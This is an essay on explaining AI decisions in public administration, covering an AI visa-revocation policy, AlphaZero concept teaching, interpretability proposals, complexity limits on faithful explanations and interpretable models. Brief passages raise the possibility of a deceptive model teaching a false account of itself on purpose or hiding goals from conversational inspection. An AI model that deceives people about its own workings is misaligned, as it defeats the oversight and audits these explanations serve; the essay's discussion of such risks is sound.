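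In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those identified. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Students saw no evidence against them, and the government did not explain how it used the AI.

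If a student learned that she would have kept her visa if she hadn't used two particular phrases, other students would learn to avoid those phrases. A list of heavily weighted phrases might include verses from the Quran, but the public wouldn't know whether some context justified giving them that weight. Pamuk would ask how developers defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used as examples, and whether the system treats students from some countries differently. She would also ask how the department weighs wrongly revoking a visa against missing a terrorist sympathiser.

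Answers would make the policy much easier to challenge, but they might do little for the students. Foreign students can't vote, and some may already have left the country. A government could answer every question frankly, satisfy most voters and keep the policy. Pamuk admits that her method guarantees nothing without an engaged public and effective ways to penalise officials. She also leaves violations of rights to the courts.

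### Whose standards should count

A stricter standard might protect people who are outnumbered. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) starts with a bank that defends refusing a loan by citing its model's past success, and an applicant who distrusts machine learning altogether. Always accepting the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while always accepting the applicant's would let anyone veto even a careful system.

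Binns appeals to *public reason*, the idea that rules must rest on principles all reasonable people could accept, such as equal basic liberty, rather than on contested doctrines such as a religion. This limits both how decisions can be justified and which complaints against them are valid. If landlords have refused tenants because of their religion, that bias is no more acceptable when a model learns it from the landlords' records. A tenant who benefited from the bias has no valid complaint when developers remove it.

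Pamuk replies that no justification will satisfy all actual citizens, so theories of this kind rely on imagined citizens who are better informed and better motivated. Real people then become an audience for justifications instead of taking part in politics. The dispute over exam grades supports her. Ofqual wanted a grade to mean the same thing at every school and in every year, while students wanted grades that reflected their own work. Both are reasonable ideas of fairness, and Binns deliberately leaves open what the shared principles are, so his standard doesn't determine which should win.

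The visa policy supports Binns's view, because a standard that admits partisan reasons gives an unpopular group little protection when its opponents are in power. One could combine the two views by using public reason to rule out some justifications and politics to choose among the rest. Pamuk could object that people also disagree politically about which reasons are reasonable.

### Systems that nobody can follow

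Pamuk acknowledges that the exam algorithm did not use machine learning. It followed rules that people had written. A reader of Ofqual's report could see that small groups got gentler treatment and work out who would benefit. A neural network might produce the same advantage without containing any such rule.

Much of her method still works after the change. People still choose what a network should optimise, and Binns observes that knowing whether a search engine favours popular or novel results may matter more than knowing exactly how it finds them. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) made an earlier proposal specifically for inscrutable algorithms, which was to explain an algorithm as a product with a goal and publish how far it achieves that goal, with the evidence. The housing agency could do this for a model it can't read, and it could also count the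 people the model refuses.

Tracing an effect back to a choice is harder. If single parents fare badly, the cause could be the past claims, the measure of success or an unintended interaction. The agency could retrain the model several times, changing one choice each time, and compare the results. This costs money but doesn't require understanding how the network works. But an opaque model may disadvantage a group that nobody has a name for, and critics couldn't discover this by reading, as they could with Ofqual's small-group rule.

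An agency can justify even less of the system when it buys a general-purpose language model. The vendor trained the model for many customers, so the agency can't present that training as a means to its own housing goals. It can defend its instructions to the model, its tests and its decision to use the model. Ananny and Crawford suggest that when even people with a complete view of a system can't describe its successes and failures, they should ask whether anyone should build it. An agency could likewise ask whether it should buy such a system.

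### When the system is justified but the refusal is wrong

Suppose the housing agency defends its higher threshold at public hearings and the legislature approves it. The agency will still wrongly refuse about 300 of every 10,000 claimants. The public has accepted that some errors will happen, but that doesn't make any of those refusals right. A defence of the agency's aims also won't help a claimant discover that a clerk typed an extra zero.

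System-level justification therefore can't replace giving individuals reasons for decisions about them. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that people subject to automated decisions have a right to understand how those decisions were made and to challenge them. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, suggests that when nobody can understand how a system produced an output, a way to challenge it may be an acceptable alternative. But people can do little with a right to challenge a decision if they don't know what grounds to raise.

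Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that what matters is understanding why the decision is correct, and they want the algorithm to provide that understanding. A caseworker could provide it instead by checking the claim against the eligibility rules and writing, for example, that the claimant's income is above the limit. That reason may have nothing to do with how the model reached its score, but the claimant can check it and would spot an extra zero in the income figure at once. If the caseworker can't find such a reason, the agency shouldn't refuse the claim.

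The timing of checks also matters. The exam regulators analysed their results mainly in aggregate, did little human review of individual grades before results day and relied on appeals to catch mistakes. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought it predictable that people would object to grades far below their teachers' predictions, and said quality checks should explore such cases. At the housing agency, a caseworker could review the most surprising refusals before the letters go out, because a family can lose its home while waiting for an appeal.

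## The case that machines can teach people what they have found

A caseworker could better review a surprising refusal if she knew what the model had detected. Most of the answers so far assume that she can't know this and look for a substitute. The remaining answer is that she might be able to learn it. On this view, "beyond comprehension" means only beyond what people can follow at present, and that limit moves as they learn. A new concept can also shorten an explanation, as "temperature" does for Weinberg's glass of water.

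Supporters of this view often cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. They claim that a machine can teach people things just beyond what they already know, not that anyone can learn anything.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The best evidence comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. Some of its strength comes from calculating power, which nobody can teach to a person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, investigated whether it also used ideas that people lacked, or old ideas in new ways, and whether top players could learn them.

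Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as a long list of numbers called activations. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

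Schut and colleagues found the weights by using AlphaZero's planning. The program searches through possible continuations of the game and selects one. They compared the selected continuation with worse ones from the same search, and had a computer look for weights that scored the selected one higher, with as few nonzero weights as possible. In a toy version with three activations, the selected continuation might give (2, 6, 1) and a worse one (2, 3, 4). Weights of (0, 1, 0) score them 6 and 3, so a single activation separates the two. In the actual study, the weights had to score the selected continuation higher at every step and against several worse ones, and the layer they mainly studied had 16,384 activations.

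This method produces many candidates, including ideas that chess players already know and ideas that work in only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

1. They used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones the program had learned late.
2. They tested whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time. They trained it on example positions, tested it on new ones, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
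3. They tested whether each concept was new to people. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and tried to rebuild the concept from the patterns of activations in each set. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of what was left.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates that reached the second step would survive both tests.

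Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world titles. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages without saying which player got which score. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth.

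| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which in one continuation let White sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

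### What four grandmasters can show

In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 after. This supports the modest claim that people can learn at least some of what a machine has worked out for itself. The journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), calls the teaching a proof of concept.

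The size of the effect is much less certain. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. If the lessons had done nothing and each player had been equally likely to do better or worse, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four doing better. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could vary. But the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

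The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Schut and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that another program could learn, and chose pupils who were already close to the frontier of human chess knowledge. The concepts they discarded weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, because many may have been familiar or useless.

Teaching is also easy to judge in chess, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A caseworker could learn from a housing model a pattern that perfectly predicts past refusals, but she would still have to ask whether those refusals were fair.

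### A teacher that keeps track of its pupil

The grandmasters learned from fixed examples and couldn't ask AlphaZero questions. A language model can hold a conversation, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability to teach people. In *agentic interpretability*, a model works out over several turns what its user knows and where they are confused, and uses this to help them understand the model better. It also volunteers explanations instead of waiting for the user to ask the right question.

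Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slower strategic play, the program would design puzzles for that weakness, answer questions and make the next puzzle a little harder. A caseworker might similarly tell a model that she knows the eligibility rules but not statistics, and work through refused applications with it. These are proposals, and Kim and colleagues don't report an experiment.

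They concede that the approach may give up completeness. A conversation covers only what the teacher and pupil happen to discuss, so it can miss important behaviour, especially if the model is trying to mislead. For high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they think methods that examine its internal workings directly may be a better fit. A public body could use these conversations to train staff but couldn't treat them as an audit.

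Conversations are also hard to evaluate, since two people who start with the same question may learn very different things. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check. They would test whether someone has learned a model's concept by asking the person to predict how the model will treat new examples. This is close to the test for whether the caseworker understands the scoring model.

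### New words for machine concepts

Teacher and pupil also need words for what they are discussing. Schut and colleagues describe one of AlphaZero's concepts roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but say such labels oversimplify. Chess masters could learn the idea from examples without having a name for it, but people in other fields may need one.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts. If researchers find something in a model that resembles "sentiment" and call it that, they may assume it matches the human idea. A new word reminds them that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways they haven't discovered. The word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, like "doomscroll".

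Their example is a word for answers that a model rates as good, written as *good* with a small *m* for "machine". They had Google's model Gemma answer each of a set of requests several times and score its own answers. They then added the new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, so that asking for a "good-m" answer made Gemma more likely to give the kind it had scored highly.

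When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good-m", Gemma gave one in rich, effusive language. When asked for one that was "extremely not good-m", it refused and talked about hazardous ingredients. Across 50 answers of each kind, Gemma scored the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The gap is small, partly because Gemma scores most things at 4. People learned something about Gemma's taste, for example that it often gives refusals its lowest scores, but ordinary words can describe all of this.

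One objection to new words is that a long description can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would stifle communication, since someone who had to describe a house every time could hardly go on to talk about houseboats and courthouses. They admit that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as successful if people can do something useful with it, which is a weaker test than whether people understand the concept behind it.

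In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to explain new words. To check an explanation, they gave it to a model in place of the word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. Some explanations included what they call machine-only synonyms, which affect the model in the same way as the new word but seem to people to be unrelated to it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a case of a word trained to mean "answer in a single sentence". The model offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for "a lack answer" made its answers much shorter. An explanation can therefore have the intended effect on a model without teaching people anything.

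### Concepts that may not translate

The word "lack" is a strange label for a familiar idea, a short answer. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that some of a model's ideas are themselves unfamiliar. They use *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a model stably represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Their hypothetical example is an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program. People might call all of these "broken expectations", but the model could be using a more precise distinction.

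In their formal argument, they treat any group of a network's internal states as a possible distinction. A network with only 300 possible states would have 2³⁰⁰ such groups, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than people could describe one by one. In an idealised network with infinitely many states, some groups have no finite description.

This doesn't show that any model has a xeno-representation. A pocket calculator also has more than 300 possible states, and nobody concludes from this that it has ideas beyond human grasp. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most of these groups are arbitrary and that a trained model may not use them, so they treat the existence of xeno-representations as a question for experiments.

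They have a better argument about where researchers have looked. Most studies start with a human idea, such as deception or refusal, and search for it inside the model. Finding many familiar ideas this way is weak evidence about what else the model contains. They propose starting from the model instead. Researchers would look for a recurring internal structure, change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes consistently, and only then ask what it means. If every interpretation remained poor while the effects stayed stable, the structure would be a candidate for a concept beyond human comprehension. They don't report finding one, and they say their examples are hypothetical.

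In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's internal representations and human chess concepts, though the program had never seen a human game. If a program can reach human ideas independently, machine concepts may often be close enough to human ones to teach. But they were looking for human concepts, so their result doesn't rule out concepts that humans don't have.

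The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Pierucci and colleagues define xeno-representations relative to the concepts people have, and people can acquire new ones. Pierucci and colleagues also hope for partial translation and, where possible, eventual full understanding. Neither side can easily settle how much people can learn from machines, because a failed lesson could mean either that the concept is beyond people or that nobody has found the right way to teach it yet.

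### Bad teachers, confident pupils and everyone else

A model has to simplify what it teaches, and may leave out the part that matters. Even an honest model can be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues compare such a model to a native speaker who talks fluently but can't state the rules of grammar. The reasons a model gives may also not be its real ones, and a deceptive model could teach a false account on purpose.

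The usual reply is to test the lesson against the system. After a lesson generated by the housing model on how it treats claims, a caseworker can predict its decisions on 50 new files and count her mistakes. Those mistakes would soon reveal a false account of the main pattern, but an omission is harder to catch. If the lesson leaves out a special rule that affects 2% of claimants, the chance that 50 random files include none of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so she could easily predict every decision correctly without meeting the rule. Kim and colleagues suggest another check, in which researchers alter parts of a model while it generates an explanation and look for contradictions. That could expose some false lessons, but it requires skills and access that a welfare agency probably lacks.

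Pupils may also think they have learned more than they have. One grandmaster in the AlphaZero study found the right first move in a puzzle, read the program's calculations and wrote that the plan "seems convincing to me". In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player probably hadn't learned the concept. They could tell only because they had set new puzzles, which is a good reason to judge lessons by results rather than by how clear they seem.

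The most serious objection for public bodies is that teaching a few experts to follow a model doesn't help the public understand it, so the public has to trust the experts. Four of the world's best chess players learned some new ideas from puzzles, but a beginner given the same puzzles would probably have learned nothing.

Supporters can answer that once one person understands an idea, she can explain it to colleagues, write it down and answer questions about it. A conversational teacher could also start from what each person knows, which could help lay people, who Kim and colleagues especially worry will fall behind. But more capable systems may keep producing new things to learn, so people could learn a great deal and still understand a smaller share of what their machines do. Hewitt and colleagues reject the hope that larger models will come to think as people do, and expect the gap between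 human and machine thinking to widen as machines surpass human experts.

Mathematicians can wait years for someone to turn a machine's proof into something they can teach, but a claimant facing an appeal deadline can't. She shouldn't have to take lessons before she can object to a refusal. Teaching helps her more if caseworkers and auditors have already learned what the machine found, because they can then say which pattern counted against her and whether it should have.

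## Whether a faithful explanation can be short enough to follow

An auditor who has learned what a model found can still mislead a claimant if the explanation left out a rare rule. A longer explanation would leave out less, but beyond some length nobody could learn it. Whether an explanation can be both complete and short is partly a mathematical question, because mathematicians can define the minimum length of a complete description.

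### The shortest complete description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the characters 01 repeated a million times, which one line of code can print even though the result is two million characters long. The shortest program for a record of two million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits.

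The complexity of a decision system is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output for every input. That program may be much shorter than the system's own code and weights. But no general method can find the shortest program, so engineers usually can't tell how much shorter a description could be.

Most possible behaviour has no short description, as a small case shows. Suppose an agency's form has ten yes-or-no questions.

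1. Applicants can fill in the form in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways.
2. A decision rule accepts or refuses each of these, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.
3. There are 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most k bits, and so at most that many explanations of that length.
4. An explanation that settles every decision fits only one rule. Explanations of up to 1,013 bits can therefore cover fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ rules, which is less than one in a thousand.

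A plain list of the 1,024 decisions takes 1,024 bits. For more than 99.9% of the rules, then, no complete explanation is more than ten bits shorter than that list.

Few rules have a short description, but agencies don't pick their rules at random, and "refuse anyone who answers no to question 3" is one of those few. Whatever rule a system follows, if an explanation determines what the system does with every input, a computer could use that explanation to reproduce the system's behaviour. The explanation and a fixed program for interpreting it would then form a complete description of that behaviour. The explanation can therefore be shorter than the shortest complete description by at most the length of the interpreting program.

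### Rao's complexity gap

Rao (2025) states the complexity gap theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Let f be a model, g an explanation of it, and K the Kolmogorov complexity of each, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the kind of computer, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for g would also compute f and be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

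Rao assumes that the model gives one definite output for each input and that people can understand only explanations below some length. He also assumes that an explanation predicts an output for every input, which many useful explanations don't do. For example, "We would have lent to you if you had earned €3,000 a month" predicts nothing about other applicants, and such an explanation can be short and entirely true however complex the model is.

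Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error at the same time. The proof considers only the worst error on any input, so the result is less sweeping than it sounds. For yes-or-no decisions, an explanation that is wrong about one file in a billion has the same worst error as one that is wrong about half of them. A law that requires a complete explanation with no error is still impossible to satisfy when the model is complex enough. Rao suspects that Article 13 of the EU AI Act has a similar problem, but an organisation may be able to interpret a system's output, as that article requires, with an explanation that is occasionally wrong.

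For rules with no pattern, Rao makes the stronger claim that even an explanation almost as long as the full list of decisions will very probably be wrong about at least a quarter of them. This can't be right, because an explanation could list 60% of the decisions and leave the reader to guess the rest, and only 20% would be wrong. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% as long as the list, so a short explanation of a patternless rule will still be very inaccurate.

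### Suzuki and Wang's four conditions

Suzuki and Wang also take into account how well the model performs. They prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality for a single question is:

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct answer

All three quantities are in bits. The surprise falls as the model's probability for the correct answer rises, and is 10 bits when that probability is 1 in 1,024. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. Someone with a completely faithful explanation could work out the model's probability for every possible answer, and would then need only as many extra bits as the surprise to identify the correct one. The explanation and those extra bits are together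 enough to produce the answer, so their combined length can't be less than the complexity.

Suppose the answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 1,000 bits. The explanation needs roughly 9,000 bits, or about 1,300 characters of plain English, which is less than a page. A program can always just print the answer, so the inequality never requires an explanation of one answer to be much longer than the answer itself, and for a yes-or-no refusal it requires almost no explanation.

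Length matters more when explaining the whole model than when explaining a single decision. One can treat 10,000 claims as one long question and the 10,000 correct decisions as its answer. If those decisions follow no short rule, any complete explanation of an accurate model must be long, and adding claims can make the shortest possible explanation longer.

The proof depends on strict definitions. A completely faithful explanation must let a computer recover the model's probabilities to any precision. Suzuki and Wang don't define interpretability, but they assume that an interpretable explanation must be short, and they prove that a completely faithful explanation can't be short. They leave partly faithful explanations to future work. They also can't calculate how complex a real environment is. They hypothesize that language is complex in their sense, and support this by pointing out that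 computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived.

They advise giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. They also accept replacing the model with a simpler one where people can tolerate worse performance.

### Faithful where it matters

The inputs on which an explanation disagrees with a model may never occur. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on Rao's theorem, gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation might fail only for combinations of measurements that are physically impossible, so no doctor would ever see it fail.

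An agency that receives 10,000 claims a year would need over 100,000 years to see every possible set of answers to a form with 30 yes-or-no questions. So a short explanation could be wrong about most possible claims but right about every claim anyone has made. The agency can test the explanation on last year's claims. If it is wrong about 2% of them, the agency should find out who those claimants are, because they may all belong to one group.

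Such a check, like a test of accuracy, holds only while the inputs stay similar to those tested. The essay adds that an adversary can look for cases where the explanation fails.

Real data also tend to be less varied than the number of variables suggests. Rao shows that if files with 1,000 variables all lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the length of an approximate explanation depends on the ten dimensions instead of the 1,000 variables. With ten steps along each dimension, a table of the model's outputs shrinks from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries to about 10¹⁰, or ten billion, which is still far too many for a person to follow.

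An explanation may cover only files very similar to the claimant's. If the score barely changes among those files, a single number predicts it accurately. That number is a faithful and short explanation, but it is of little use to a claimant who wants to know what would change her score.

Finally, some tasks are simple. If a short program can do the job, that program is its own complete explanation.

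### A hundred readers

A group can learn a longer explanation than any one of its members can. If a hundred people each take a different part, together they can learn at most a hundred times as much as one person. They could read the 7 billion weights from the earlier example in about five months instead of 42 years.

A complete explanation can quickly outgrow even a hundredfold gain in how much people can follow. Suppose a rule has no pattern, so that only a full table of its decisions explains it, and one person can master a table with 1,024 entries. That table covers every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Each further question doubles the table, so a hundred people dividing it among themselves could manage sixteen questions (65,536 entries) but not seventeen (131,072). Thirty questions would take about a million people.

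A table is also unusually easy to divide, because each entry makes sense without the others. In most systems the parts affect one another, and somebody has to understand how. Suppose each of the hundred people can master 500 pages, so the group can master 50,000. Anyone explaining a result that involves every part can also master only 500 pages, which allows five for each part. The group can explain such results only if everything about a part that matters to the rest fits into those five pages.

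More readers make this harder. A thousand people who can each hold 500 pages could hold 500,000 between them, but the person who combines their parts, with the same limit, would have half a page for each. Layers of management don't remove the problem. If ten coordinators each combine ten parts, a director can spend 50 pages on each coordinator's area, but each coordinator has to condense 5,000 pages into those 50.

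The hundred could avoid all this by dividing up the model's arithmetic and passing their results along. They would get the right score, but nobody could say why the claimant received it. They would therefore fail the earlier condition that a group can combine its parts to answer questions.

### Choosing a model that people can read

These limits apply to explanations of complex models, but an agency may not need a complex model. Before Rao, Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the model and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and its readers don't know which. Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start when the stakes are high.

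She adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model works. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the American data she has used, so a rule based on race might accurately predict the outputs of a model that never uses race. A judge who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

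Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent recognisable things, such as income. She also argues that readable models can become more accurate because they help people notice what is wrong with the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

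### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Evidence for Rudin's view predates her article. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's earlier finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In a more recent and much larger test, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 respondents to an American health survey had ever had a heart attack. One was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each variable and a surface for some pairs of variables, then adds up the results. People can plot each curve and surface to see what it contributes.

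The scores use the same ranking measure as Wu and Zhang's test on identity photos. On this measure, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.8430 |
| TabICL, a large pre-trained model | 0.8440 |

All ten models scored within 0.0045 of one another. Earlier studies had reported scores near 0.89, but they let models use a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often follow from the disease. Removing those two items lowered every model's score by about 0.05, so the choice of data mattered roughly ten times as much as the choice of model. The readable model also helped Bin Tareaf and colleagues correct an unfairness. At the threshold they chose, the share of heart attacks it detected was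 about 13 percentage points lower for women than for men. They reduced the gap to about one point by editing the parts of the model that used sex and adjusting the baseline for each group. Other methods that don't require a readable model worked equally well, but the edits left a record that people could inspect.

Simple models don't always perform as well as complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) tests a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable. The comparison covers seven tabular datasets and uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight.

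| Dataset | Better of logistic regression and decision tree | XNNTab | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| CH | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| AD | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| SB | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| CA | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| CO | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| GE | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

On five of the datasets, a simple model came within 0.05 of the best opaque one. It fell short by about 0.10 on CO and by 0.19 on GE. XNNTab closed nearly all of the gap on GE but less than half of it on CO. One likely reason for such gaps is that the outcome depends on interactions among many variables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models that add up separate contributions lose accuracy when such interactions dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

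A model can also count as interpretable without being easy to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the surfaces an explainable boosting machine learns for pairs of variables are often too irregular for an expert to check. Koike's alternative adds up a small number of smooth hills and valleys, fifteen in the main tests. On a dataset about bicycle sharing, where interactions matter a great deal, the typical errors were:

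| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine, single variables only | 99.8 |
| Koike's model with fifteen smooth surfaces | 66.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine with pairs | 49.4 |

The smoother model's errors were about a third larger than those of the boosting machine with pairs. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin calls a myth, was partly real here, because people had to give up some accuracy to get surfaces they could check.

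An agency can't easily predict how much accuracy, if any, it will lose by using a readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Two methods were usually the best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently the best at sorting cases into two classes, as a housing agency does, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably show which method would be. The agency would have to build several readable models and compare them with an opaque one on its own claims. If the best readable model is just as accurate, including for small groups, the agency has little reason to use the opaque one.

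### Language, and abilities that no one can write down

Rudin's case is weaker for images and weakest for language. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, claims that researchers have made image-recognition networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy. Those networks are still much harder to follow than a three-rule model. For open-ended work with language, such as answering questions or summarising any letter a claimant might send, nobody has built a model that people can follow and that performs as well as a large language model.

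An agency can still limit what it asks a language model to do. The model could pick out facts from a claimant's letters, such as how much rent she owes. A caseworker could check those facts, and a points table could turn them into a decision. Nobody could fully explain how the model picked out the facts, but the claimant could dispute them and follow every later step.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, thinks the lack of a readable equivalent is unavoidable. The argument runs as follows:

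1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. A set of human-readable rules would then describe what it does with every input.
3. Such a set would amount to an expert system, a program of if-then rules like those that engineers wrote in the 1980s after interviewing specialists.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So no set of readable rules can cover everything a language model does.

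Cheng infers that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

The fourth step is true of the expert systems people built, but it doesn't follow that every possible set of rules is weaker. A computer runs a language model by following exact instructions, and in principle someone could write these out as if-then rules. The rules would be just as capable as the model but far too long to read. If Cheng excludes them for their length, the counting argument already covers that obstacle.

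Cheng replies that no number of separate rules can capture some kinds of knowledge, so the obstacle isn't length. The example is Cook Ding, a master butcher in an ancient Chinese story, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and much else, each continuously affecting the others. That may be true of a butcher's skill, but a language model runs on digital hardware, and its weights are separate numbers, each stored in a fixed number of bits.

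The word "exactly" is also hard to defend. A language model that correctly applies an income limit does something valuable that can be written as a one-line rule. Other behaviour is baffling and has no obvious value, as when the model treated "lack" as a request for a short answer. The history of expert systems supports the more modest claim that people have so far failed to write readable rules for much of what language models do well.

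Cheng has a better point about practice. A caseworker who studied a few hundred of a language model's decisions might learn to predict the next one without being able to state a rule, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles. She could warn a colleague that a refusal looked odd, but she couldn't give the claimant a reason.

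## Whether explanations improve the judgement of people and groups

If a housing agency decides claims with a points table, its caseworkers can follow every step. People who demand explanations and people who propose substitutes for them mostly assume that this helps caseworkers catch more of the table's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and measuring how well they decide.

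### A visible model and its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a simple weighted sum. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model had two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. The two versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's estimates came from how the model was presented.

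In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output for a new apartment, so by that test they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input version, although both groups would have done better by copying the model.

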